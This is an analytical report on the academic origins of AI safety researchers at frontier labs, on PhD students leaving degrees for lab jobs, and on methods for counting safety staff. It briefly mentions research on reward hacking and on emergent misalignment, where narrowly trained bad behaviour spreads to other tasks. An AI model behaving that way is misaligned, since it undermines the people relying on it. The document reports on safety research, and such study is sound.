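The companies have also been recruiting professors recently. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind together employed more than 80 current and former professors, and that observers thought the true number was higher. The total includes people who joined over several years and in all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show how many were safety researchers or how many were on leave in 2026.

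Most of the people from Berkeley and Stanford who can be identified took jobs outside the three labs' safety and alignment teams. Jelani Nelson, the head of Berkeley's EECS department, joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to ktwu01's *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？*, a self-published Chinese analysis that cites Berkeley's announcement of his industrial leave and Anthropic's confirmation of the move. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist, joined Meta in July, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which relays reporting by The Information.

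Stanford has also lost economists for now. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint from the Washington Post, reports that since May Google and Anthropic had hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, one of them from Stanford. That work falls outside the definition of a safety role. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) names two business school professors who are away this year, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, but does not describe either as holding a safety job. None of these 2026 moves is a confirmed safety placement from Berkeley or Stanford. The clearest case from either faculty is still Anca Dragan at Google DeepMind.

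"On leave" can mean several things. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, the big labs often let established professors keep their university posts and continue supervising students. Some professors told the magazine that this was as common as ever, but Bari of New York University thought it had declined. Leave can also last for years. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, is still on leave from Johns Hopkins, according to BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026).

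Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, told The Information that he expects most colleagues who have gone to AI labs on leave to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's computing resources and return to research with poorly equipped graduate students. If he is right, fewer professors will come back to teach students what they learned in industry. TuttoTech already mentions cancelled courses and fewer chances to work with leading researchers.

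TuttoTech also gives an estimate that academics who move to industry publish 65% less, and says the papers companies still publish tend to be about safety rather than what their most advanced models can do. Publications may therefore overstate safety researchers' share of a lab.

An advisor inside a lab could still greatly help a student who wants to work there. Abbeel's time at OpenAI fits this idea, but the evidence from safety teams is weak. Dragan advised both Rohin Shah, who joined DeepMind before she did, and Carroll, who went to OpenAI.

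## Why do some students leave their PhDs for safety jobs?

When people say that a student "dropped out" to join a frontier lab, the student may have done any of these things:

- taken the job near the end of the degree and finished soon afterwards;
- gone on leave, usually for a limited time;
- given up the doctorate and left with a master's degree;
- withdrawn without any degree from the programme.

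John Schulman and Paul Christiano lost very little by starting at OpenAI before they had their PhDs. Schulman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and received his Berkeley PhD in 2016, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Is Joining Anthropic*, which quotes CNBC. Christiano writes in *AI alignment* that he began working on OpenAI's safety team in January 2017, and his dissertation is from the same year.

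Trenton Bricken was a third-year PhD student at Harvard in early 2023, according to *Trenton Bricken CV*. By that October, he was a core contributor to Anthropic's first large study of sparse autoencoders, and his homepage said he had paused his doctoral research for the foreseeable future. His leave could easily have been mistaken for quitting, but he later returned and finished the degree, as MATS's *Trenton Bricken* and The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken* confirm. His thesis was about sparse representations in brains and artificial networks, which is close to his work at Anthropic, so the job may have helped him finish. He had also been a visiting researcher at Berkeley's Redwood Center, but that does not make him a Berkeley alumnus.

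Howard Yen went on leave more recently. Danqi Chen, his advisor at Princeton, lists him as a PhD student on leave at Anthropic but doesn't name his team, so it is unconfirmed whether he works on safety.

No safety researcher is confirmed to have left a Berkeley or Stanford PhD with a master's. The best-known Stanford students to leave that way are Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who left to run Google.

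| Student | University | Job taken before finishing | What happened to the PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Berkeley | OpenAI, cofounder | Finished in 2016 |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | OpenAI, safety | Finished in 2017 |
| Trenton Bricken | Harvard | Anthropic, interpretability | Paused, then finished |
| Micah Carroll | Berkeley | OpenAI, safety | On leave |
| Howard Yen | Princeton | Anthropic, team unknown | On leave |
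| Collin Burns | Berkeley | OpenAI, Superalignment | No degree known |

### Collin Burns leaves Berkeley

Burns was in the second year of his PhD when he discussed his work on finding answers without labels. By December 2023 he was at OpenAI, so he must have left by the middle of his third year. His homepage lists no degree, and whether he formally withdrew, let a leave of absence run out or took a master's isn't public.

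He hasn't confirmed why he went either, but his views as a student suggest a reason. He expected human feedback to fail for superhuman models, and he wanted to study problems as similar as possible to the ones future systems would pose. OpenAI could let him experiment on GPT-4, which wasn't possible at Berkeley.

Burns's job on OpenAI's Superalignment team proved less stable than a PhD. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, around when he would have been finishing his third year at Berkeley. That August, Fortune named him among the safety researchers who had left the company. After leaving OpenAI, he joined Anthropic.

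In 2026 the US Commerce Department picked him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026), the department replaced him during his onboarding with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says Fall's predecessor left less than a week after taking office, and mentions reports that the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. In both accounts, his lack of a doctorate had not stopped officials from choosing him.

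### The argument for leaving

The case for going early usually rests on four premises:

1. AI may transform the world before the student graduates.
2. Labs have models and computing power that universities lack.
3. Labs don't require the degree.
4. Labs pay far more.

If all four are true, a student who finishes the PhD seems to give up a lot only to start safety work later. The first three are about how much good the student can do, while the fourth is mostly about the student's own life, though they could donate the money.

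### How much time is left?

A student who started an American PhD this autumn would normally finish in 2031 or 2032. Some people at the labs think that may be too late. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that former colleagues there and at OpenAI sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The claim doesn't include a probability. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future.

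Short timelines don't settle the matter anyway. Count a year of lab work as worth 1 and a year of doctoral research as worth *f*. Suppose the student needs *d* more years to graduate, *T* years after that still matter, and having finished makes each of those later years better by a fraction *g*. Leaving is worth d + T, and finishing is worth df + (1 + g)T. Finishing is therefore better if

gT > d(1 − f).

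If a student has two years left, their doctoral research is half as useful as lab work, and a finished PhD would make them 10% more effective, then finishing is worthwhile only if *T* is more than 10 years. A student who is sure that AI will change everything in five years should therefore leave. One who thinks *T* is equally likely to be 2 or 20 years should stay, but only just, because the average is 11.

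The answer depends at least as much on the quality of the PhD. If the student's doctoral research is 90% as useful as lab work, *T* only has to be more than 2 years. A student with a good advisor and a relevant topic can believe in quite short timelines and still have good reason to finish.

Two considerations could shift the calculation back towards leaving. Work done in the next couple of years may matter more than later work, because companies are settling their safety practices now. If those two years count double, the threshold in the first example rises from 10 years to 20. Also, *g* might be zero or negative for someone who would learn more at a lab than at a university.

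### Better models, fewer permissions

The premise about computing power is the hardest to dispute. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, concludes in its summary of a study of 42,000 AI researchers that few universities can afford the fixed costs of modern AI research. Burns's weak-to-strong experiments, for example, would have been hard to run at Berkeley.

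Plenty of important safety research can be done outside the big AI labs. Owain Evans, who has a PhD from MIT, runs a small Berkeley non-profit called Truthful AI. In 2025 he and his collaborators discovered emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to other tasks. They found it by retraining GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sells to the public. Only OpenAI could look inside the model, and its interpretability researchers then studied the effect with sparse autoencoders. The field needed both groups, and it would have been worse off if OpenAI had already hired everyone in Evans's group.

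Outsiders are also freer to publish and to criticise. Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind because it was difficult to get papers approved, and even then he kept the details of his internal complaints private. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them.

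PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 because he thought he could be more effective outside. His job was closer to policy than to safety. Coxon, too, became widely known only after he resigned. But people listened to both men partly because they had worked inside a lab. A student who never joins one would have an outsider's freedom but lack the inside knowledge.

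### What the degree is still good for

Labs hire people without doctorates, and one of Chen's undergraduates went straight to OpenAI. But Tianyu Gao and Mengzhou Xia, who finished their PhDs with her in 2025, went to Meta and OpenAI respectively and also have assistant professorships waiting for them. A student who leaves early can probably get the company job but would struggle to get the professorship.

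Finishing his PhD doesn't seem to have hurt Wes Gurnee's career. He was already working on interpretability as a MATS fellow in the winter of 2022–23, then completed his PhD at MIT and joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. Adam Gleave spent time at DeepMind, took his Berkeley PhD under Stuart Russell and co-founded the non-profit FAR AI, according to his Foresight Institute biography. Waiting worked out for both men, but students who finished and then learned that the job was no longer available are harder to identify.

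A PhD also gives a student several years to learn how to choose a problem, with an advisor whose job includes teaching. As a student, Burns complained that too much of the alignment field was concentrated on a few approaches, and wanted more people to start from first principles. Starting from first principles is easier in a university than on a team with a model to release. But a student whose advisor has gone on leave to a company may get more attention from a senior colleague at a lab.

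Foreign students also have to consider their immigration status. A student on the usual F-1 visa who withdraws normally loses the right to stay in the US, and even a leave of absence can end that status. Students who finish a degree in science or engineering have generally been allowed to work in the US for up to three years without a separate work visa. A master's can also qualify, so leaving with one may be much better than leaving without a degree. Some programmes help with immigration. For example, a Berkeley fellowship that Evans advertises offers visas to people from outside the US.

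### The pay gap

The best-paid AI researchers earn far more in industry than in universities. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, earnings for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Top industry pay therefore went from about two times top academic pay to about five times.

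Most researchers who leave academia aren't in the top 1%. Those who permanently left academia earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within it. They also became 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year, and took out many more patents. These figures cover all AI research, so they may not hold for safety researchers.

For a student, it is more useful to compare taking the lab job now with taking it after graduation. Anthropic has advertised research jobs at over $300,000 a year. A student who lives on $50,000 a year would forgo about $500,000 in pay before tax, not counting shares, by staying at university for two more years. That is a lot of money to turn down for a degree the employer doesn't require. It also gives students a reason to distrust their own conclusion that the world needs them to leave immediately.

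### What advisers recommend

Career advice about PhDs is divided. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team and has a PhD himself, told Business Insider in August 2025 that AI would have moved on by the time a new student finished. He suggested a niche such as AI for biology, or no doctorate at all. 80,000 Hours says in its guidance on technical safety research that a PhD is useful training for people who want to lead research, but that many other jobs don't need one.

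Tarifi's advice is mainly for people deciding whether to start a PhD. It applies less to a student with a year left, who has already done most of the work.

There is no good survey of what PhD advisors tell their students. Chen treats leave as normal enough to include on her public list. If the university and visa allow it, leave seems clearly better than withdrawing for students who are unsure, because they can try the job before giving up the degree. Some people move from a lab to a PhD instead, as Nathan Hu did when he left Anthropic for Stanford.

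### Do safety students leave more often?

Nobody has published data that would answer this. Not finishing a PhD is common in any case. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, followed students who entered American and Canadian doctoral programmes in the early 1990s. About 57% of students across all fields had a PhD within ten years, but only about four in ten in computer science. Some of the others were still enrolled. These students also went through the dot-com boom, when companies were hiring programmers quickly.

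The figure is old, and Berkeley and Stanford may do better than the average programme. It still suggests that a computing student doesn't need an unusual reason to leave.

The Becker Friedman Institute found that young researchers drove the move from universities to industry, but this doesn't explain why some students leave their PhDs for safety jobs. The finding concerns researchers in general, not students who abandon their degrees, and those researchers mostly went to companies at least 20 years old, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

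A proper test would take everyone who started a machine learning PhD in the same year and compare the shares of safety students and other students who had finished ten years later. Lists of alumni at labs can't replace this, because they leave out the students who stayed. Small groups would also make the results uncertain. If a centre admitted 20 safety students and each had a 40% chance of finishing within ten years, the expected number without a degree would be 12, but chance could easily produce anything from about 8 to 16. CHAI's current list has 20 PhD students, so even complete records from CHAI could reveal only a very large difference.

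## How can the academic origins of safety researchers be measured?

None of the three labs publishes a list of its safety staff or their degrees, so outsiders have to put together a *roster*, a fixed public list of people that serves as a sample of a team, and then look up where each person studied. The choice of roster can matter more than any later step, because every public source of names is more likely to include some people than others.

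| Source of names | Whom it misses | Whom it overcounts |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of papers and system cards | Staff who rarely publish | Prolific authors, interns, outside co-authors |
| Advisors' alumni pages | Students whose professors keep no page; many who left early | Successful alumni; students with two advisors |
| Company hiring posts | People who joined without an announcement | Temporary visitors; people who have since left |
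| Professional profiles | People with no profile or a vague job title | People with outdated profiles |
| Volunteer databases | Recent hires; people the volunteers haven't heard of | People who have moved on |
| Surveys | People who don't reply | People whose careers went well |

A system card is a lab's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Like a paper, it may credit people from many teams. Counting a name each time it appears, instead of counting each person once, adds to the error. Suppose three papers have five authors each, and the only Berkeley graduate is on all three. If nobody else appears twice, Berkeley has 3 of the 15 names (20%) but only 1 of the 13 people (8%).

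Alumni pages help measure what share of a program's graduates took safety roles at the labs. CHAI's list, for example, shows that two of its 15 former PhD students had confirmed safety roles there. Calculating what share of the labs' safety staff came from CHAI would require a list of those staff.

OpenAI's welcome posts from 2016 are better for this purpose because the company wrote them before anyone knew which newcomers would become famous. Job postings are now easier to find than welcome posts. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which can show what kinds of researchers they want but not whom they hired.

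### AI Watch and the surveys

AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice develops with a few contributors and little money, tracks people and organisations connected with AI safety. As of its June 2024 update, it listed 9,061 positions, but the subject was unknown for 8,928 of them. It had no end date for 6,172, so readers often can't tell whether someone still holds a job. Rice warns that the table of subjects will only be useful in the future.

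Even famous people have incomplete entries. Jan Leike is listed under four organisations, but not OpenAI, where he had led alignment until the previous month, or Anthropic, which he had just joined. Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes, apparently the same person, have separate entries. The OpenAI list is too broad to be used to count safety researchers, since its 363 names include Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer.

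AI Watch's start dates are also misleading. It lists 931 positions that started in 2021 and only 534 that started in 2023, although other counts show the field growing quickly in those years. The volunteers probably had less time or money for data entry.

Asking the companies would be simpler. In the survey published in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on each safety team, with each person counted only once, and asked them to distinguish work on the safety of current products from longer-term research. One company replied that the matter was confidential. Five of nine companies responded to the institute's 2026 survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

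### How many safety researchers are there?

The most widely reported estimate comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column published in March. Olson argued that the labs invest very little in safety compared with making their systems more powerful. The labs wouldn't give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

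Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an article reprinted in Mint. They made up about 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

Glass.ai used a broad definition, considering people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who report security flaws for a reward and usually aren't employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still objected that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better figure. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, which may be true but makes its objection almost impossible to check.

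Other estimates are much lower. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Anthropic at 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The author used Google's Gemini to help find organisations, then visited their websites. The estimates for the three labs are based partly on their research agendas and publications.

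The three labs would then have only 85 of the field's technical staff of about 620. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that the post counts people at safety organisations and so misses many researchers elsewhere, and the author agreed. The spreadsheet also does some overcounting, because it lists Apart Research twice.

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too low. According to a comment on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 summary of the team's work, the AGI alignment and frontier safety teams could be counted as having anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundaries. This range left out people working on present-day safety and on robustness to hostile inputs. The teams had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, so they are unlikely to have shrunk to 30 by 2025.

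The figure of 15 for OpenAI is close to the estimate Daniel Kokotajlo gave Goldman of how many AGI safety staff remained there in August 2024. A roster from before the departures would have been wrong about nearly half the team.

These differences are large enough to change any conclusion about universities. Suppose a search finds 20 Berkeley and Stanford alumni in safety roles at Anthropic. They would be half of a staff of 40 but only 17% of a staff of 119. Both percentages would be unsound, because the alumni and the total have to be counted from the same roster and here they come from different lists.

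### A procedure other people could repeat

A careful count would go like this:

1. Fix a roster and a date, such as everyone a paper credits as a member of a lab's alignment team on the day it came out. Do this before looking up anyone's education, or it will be tempting to pick the roster with the most striking result.
2. Decide from each person's work who held a safety role on that date. Mark unclear cases as unclear.
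3. Find each person's doctorate and advisors. A university library's record of a dissertation is the best evidence for a finished PhD, but a homepage or CV may be the only evidence for an unfinished one. Record postdocs separately. If no degree turns up, write "unknown", not "no PhD".
4. Have a second person repeat steps 2 and 3 without seeing the first person's answers. Settle disagreements by going back to the evidence.
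5. Publish the number of unknowns along with the totals.

The percentage of cases on which the two coders agree can look better than it is. Say they each classify 50 people and each put 40 in safety roles. If they agree on 46, that is 92%. But if both had handed out their 40 labels at random, they would still have agreed about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

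κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A low value usually means that the definition of a safety role needs revising. Two coders can also agree but both be wrong, for instance if they rely on the same outdated homepage.

### Fifty invented researchers

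Imagine a roster of 50 people in safety roles. Twenty are confirmed doctoral alumni of Berkeley or Stanford, 20 are confirmed not to be, and the other 10 are unknown. If none of the 10 turns out to be an alumnus, the share is 20/50, or 40%. If all of them do, it is 30/50, or 60%. With A confirmed alumni, U unknowns and n people in total,

A/n ≤ share ≤ (A + U)/n.

Analysts often drop the unknowns and report 20/40, or 50%. This assumes that the untraced researchers attended Berkeley and Stanford at the same rate as the others. Someone who has spent weeks reading those two universities' alumni pages will have missed fewer of their graduates than of other universities', so the true share may well be nearer 40%.

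The rule about who counts can affect the result as much as the unknowns can. For example, 8 of the 20 confirmed non-alumni might never have enrolled in a PhD, and 4 of the other 12 might have done a postdoc at Berkeley or Stanford after a doctorate elsewhere.

| Rule | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the roster; only doctoral alumni count | 20/50 = 40% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Leave out people who never enrolled in a PhD | 20/42 = 48% | 30/42 = 71% |
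| Everyone on the roster; postdocs also count | 24/50 = 48% | 34/50 = 68% |
| Make both changes | 24/42 = 57% | 34/42 = 81% |

All four rows describe the same 50 people, but the two universities' share ranges from 40% to 81%. A writer could honestly choose either figure to make the universities look more or less important, so readers need to know the counting rule and the number of unknowns to interpret either one.

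These ranges account only for missing information. If the 50 were a random sample from a much larger staff, sampling error would add up to about 14 percentage points either way. Rosters usually aren't random samples, and no formula corrects for that.

### Comparing a university with its size

Large departments produce more graduates, so they are likely to have more of them on any team. The *representation ratio* adjusts for this by dividing a university's share of a team's doctorates by its share of all doctorates in the relevant fields.

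Say a team has 40 people with doctorates, 8 of them from one university. Over the same years, that university awarded 100 of the 2,000 doctorates in computer science. Then

ratio = (8/40) / (100/2,000) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.

The university's graduates are four times as common on the team as in the field. If everyone on the team came from that field, 8% of the university's graduates joined the team, compared with 2% of all graduates.

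Choosing which fields to count is the hard part. Anthropic's early staff included several physicists, so physics arguably belongs in the comparison. If adding physics and neuroscience brings the total to 8,000 doctorates, 240 of them from this university, its share falls to 3% and the ratio rises to 6.7. If the comparison covers only machine learning, and the university awarded 60 of the field's 500 doctorates, the ratio is 1.7. I would distrust any single ratio reported without the alternatives.

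Official statistics generally count only finished doctorates, so the numerator has to leave out people like Collin Burns and Micah Carroll. For a team in London, the comparison also has to include British and other European universities. On a small team, one person can change the ratio a lot. One graduate among five people with doctorates gives a ratio of 4, as in the first example, but two would give 8 and none would give 0.

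### Students with several advisors

The usual way to avoid counting these students more than once is to give each of *k* advisors 1/k of the student.

The number of placements per advisor depends on how co-advised students are credited. For example, among five of Berkeley's robustness and security students who took safety roles (including Erik Jones, whose role is only probable), Wagner advised Nicholas Carlini and Steinhardt advised Jones. Steinhardt and Klein co-advised Burns and Ruiqi Zhong, and Klein and Song co-advised Eric Wallace. If each co-advisor gets full credit, Steinhardt and Klein have 3 placements each and Wagner and Song have 1 each, a total of 8 for 5 people. If co-advisors split the credit, Steinhardt has 2, Klein 1.5, Wagner 1 and Song 0.5, a total of 5.

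Splitting credit equally between two advisors is only a convention, since one may meet the student every week while the other only signs forms. It is therefore worth publishing both split and unsplit counts, and using the split counts for totals. The same method works for someone who did doctoral study at two universities, such as Jonathan Ho, though he should count once in a combined figure for Berkeley and Stanford.

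### Did the university make the difference?

Even a perfectly measured ratio of 4 wouldn't show that the university caused anyone to work on safety, because its students may have wanted to before they arrived. Suppose half of all students who start a PhD wanting a safety job at a lab get one, as do 5% of other students. If 30 of one university's 100 new PhD students want such a job, about 18.5 of the 100 will get one (15 + 3.5). If only 5 of another university's 100 want one, about 7 will. The first university supplies more than twice as many people without having changed anyone's chances.

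Nathan Hu was clearly interested in safety before his Stanford PhD, since he had already held a safety job. Rohin Shah is harder to classify, because he changed his subject to safety during his doctorate but was also running effective altruism groups. Admissions also matter, because Berkeley and Stanford can choose among very strong applicants, many of whom would have had good careers after studying anywhere. Living near the labs and having friends there may also help.

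The most informative comparison would be between people who were admitted to both Berkeley and a similar university but chose differently. Their application essays would show who was already interested in safety. If those who chose Berkeley took more safety jobs than equally interested people who went elsewhere, something about being there probably mattered, although the two groups may differ in ways their essays don't reveal. Universities have these records but don't publish them.

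One could also estimate CHAI's effect by comparing Berkeley before and after the centre opened in 2016 with a similar university that had no such centre. Suppose the share of AI students entering safety rose from 2% to 10% at Berkeley and from 2% to 6% at the other university. The estimated effect is then (10 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 4 percentage points, half of Berkeley's increase. This works only if the two shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also wouldn't separate the effect of good teaching from the centre's ability to attract students who were already interested in safety.

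Separating the effect of location from that of friendship would take different data. If living nearby matters, Berkeley and Stanford alumni should be less common on Google DeepMind's London teams than on its Californian ones. To test the effect of friendship, one could compare students in the same research group who had already written papers with people at a lab with those who had not. Both tests are imperfect because graduates choose where to live, and labs may approach the best students first for both papers and jobs.

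### Keeping files on people

A study like this collects facts about named people who never agreed to take part. Each fact may be public, but a table of hundreds of people's employers, teams, advisors and degrees would help someone planning to steal a model by tricking staff with access to it. European data protection law generally applies to personal data even when it is already public, which is relevant to any study of the London teams.

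Coders should record only the information needed for the count, using pages meant for professional use. They don't need to guess anyone's nationality, health or reasons for leaving a PhD. Some entries in AI Watch give only a first name and an initial. A coder might find the surname, but should instead mark the person's education as unknown and accept a wider range for the count.

Totals can also identify people. If a report lists one member of a six-person team as having left Stanford without a degree, colleagues will know who it is. Combining small categories prevents this but makes the result less detailed. Publishing only totals also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. A reasonable compromise is to name the public roster and the coding rules, let a second team check the individual records in confidence, and give everyone on the roster a way to correct their own entry.

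## How much of the early safety staff came through Berkeley and Stanford?

Between 2016 and 2018, four OpenAI employees helped write three influential papers on AI safety. Three of them had been doctoral students at Berkeley or Stanford, and the fourth, Dario Amodei, had been a postdoc at Stanford. None of the eight DeepMind researchers who wrote safety papers in 2017 has a confirmed link to either university, but the education of six of them is unknown, and both groups are very small.

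These numbers come from the author lists of six papers published between 2016 and 2023, so they leave out some early safety researchers, such as Joshua Achiam.

### The author lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed using experiments on ordinary machine learning systems to study accidents, in which a system does harm its designers didn't intend. It focused on five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, oversight when checking every action is impractical, safe exploration, and situations unlike those in training.

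*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors. Three worked at Google Brain, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was one at Berkeley. Researchers were still using the paper's list of problems years later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real cases to examine what such frameworks miss when a system fails outside the laboratory.

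The next paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. It had two authors from OpenAI, three from DeepMind, and Tom Brown, who listed no employer. Brockman had welcomed Brown to OpenAI that January, so Brown may have left by June or not listed the company.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) was written by Leike, Martic and colleagues, who all worked at DeepMind, though Tom Everitt also listed the Australian National University. Irving and two colleagues, all at OpenAI, proposed debate between AI systems in 2018.

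The last two author lists are longer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) has 22 authors at Anthropic, who wanted to make a chatbot "helpful, honest, and harmless". *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) has 12 authors at OpenAI, who described it as a joint project of the Superalignment Generalization team.

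### One rule for everyone

Each author goes in one column of the table below. Someone who was still a student when the paper came out counts as finished if they later got the degree. "Postdoc only" means their only research post at Berkeley or Stanford was a postdoc. "None" means they trained elsewhere, according to their public biography, or have no degree.

"Unknown" means only that the count has no confirmed education for that person. A homepage or a library's dissertation record would probably settle many of these cases quickly. Christiano, by contrast, states on his homepage that he did his PhD in Berkeley's theory group, and NIST (2024), the US standards agency that hired him, gives the same university.

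| Paper | Authors | Finished PhD | Unfinished PhD | Postdoc only | None | Unknown | Share of doctoral alumni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50–67% |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 17–50% |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0–75% |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
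| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 9–73% |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8–83% |
| All authorships | 57 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 32 | 16–72% |
| Distinct people | 46 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 30 | 15–80% |

The low end of each range assumes that no author whose education is unknown is an alumnus, and the high end assumes that they all are. For all 46 people, the range is 7 to 37 alumni. Confirming one person's education would narrow it by one, or about two percentage points.

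The true shares are probably closer to the low end of each range, because Berkeley and Stanford graduates were easier to find than others. Excluding the unknowns would give 7 alumni out of 16 people, or 44%, which is probably too high.

The seven confirmed doctoral alumni are Christiano, Schulman and Collin Burns from Berkeley, and Steinhardt, Geoffrey Irving, Tom Henighan and Sam McCandlish from Stanford. Burns is the only one not known to have completed the doctorate. The three postdocs, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Ilya Sutskever, were all at Stanford.

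Stanford comes out slightly ahead of Berkeley, even though Berkeley had a centre for AI safety, CHAI. None of the seven was a student there, at least partly because CHAI's first new students wouldn't normally have finished until about 2021.

Some of the "none" entries could be disputed. OpenAI introduced Jack Clark as a technology journalist and Catherine Olsson as an MIT graduate, and Brown had studied at MIT before working at start-ups. These introductions don't mention a doctorate at either university, but they aren't full CVs. A stricter coder would move all three to "unknown", which would raise the top of Anthropic's range from 73% to 86%.

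### People and authorships

Counting authorships instead of people makes little difference to the overall share of doctoral alumni, which starts at 16% by one count and 15% by the other. It matters more for the postdocs, because Amodei, a former Stanford postdoc, is on four of the six papers and would be counted four times.

Counting authorships instead of distinct authors makes the clearest difference in the papers from before 2019, which have 23 authorships but only 16 distinct authors. Doctoral alumni account for at least 6 of the 23 authorships (26%) and 4 of the 16 authors (25%). If postdocs also count, the shares rise to 9 of 23 (39%) and 5 of 16 (31%). The eight-point gap between them comes from counting Amodei three times.

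Jan Leike, who took his doctorate in Australia, is on three papers from two labs. Repetition can therefore exaggerate other universities' contributions as well.

### Who was on the payroll?

*Concrete Problems* had six authors, three of them Berkeley or Stanford doctoral alumni, but two of those alumni were still at their universities at the time. Of the four authors who worked at a lab, only Schulman is a confirmed alumnus. Alumni therefore made up either 25% or 50% of the lab group, depending on where Dan Mané of Google Brain studied.

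Both of the students later worked at OpenAI, as did Amodei and Olah, so at least five of the six authors were there at some point. The author list is quite a good guide to who would soon join a lab, though a poor one to lab staff in 2016.

The next table counts only people whose papers list them at a lab, once per lab and period. It leaves out Steinhardt, as well as Brown's listing in the human-preferences paper.

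| Lab and period | People | Confirmed doctoral alumni | Possible share | Share if half the unknowns were alumni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, 2016 | 3 | 0 | 0–33% | 17% |
| OpenAI, 2016–18 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| DeepMind, 2017 | 8 | 0 | 0–75% | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2021 | 22 | 2 | 9–73% | 41% |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 12 | 1 | 8–83% | 46% |

OpenAI's early share of 75% is exact, but counting one or two people differently would change it. Schulman did general research at OpenAI in those years, so a count restricted to safety roles would exclude him and give two out of three. If Brown was still an employee, adding him would give three out of five. Making both changes would give two out of four.

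Chance could also have produced such a high share. If a third of all safety researchers at the time had been doctoral alumni of the two universities, a random group of four would include at least three alumni about 11% of the time. These four were also not a random sample. Christiano and Schulman had written *Concrete Problems* with Amodei, who led OpenAI's early safety work, and colleagues who already know each other are likely to write papers together, wherever the rest of the staff studied.

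Still, the two universities were clearly important to OpenAI's first safety group, since even on the least favourable of these counts, half the people had been doctoral students there. The evidence doesn't support extending this to early AI safety in general, because the Google Brain and DeepMind lists include no confirmed doctoral alumni of either university.

The two confirmed alumni at Anthropic in 2021, Henighan and McCandlish, are both physicists. Neither is among the six people the paper lists as core research contributors, but Henighan is one of three it credits for core infrastructure. The education of all six core research contributors is unknown, so the alumni share of that group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

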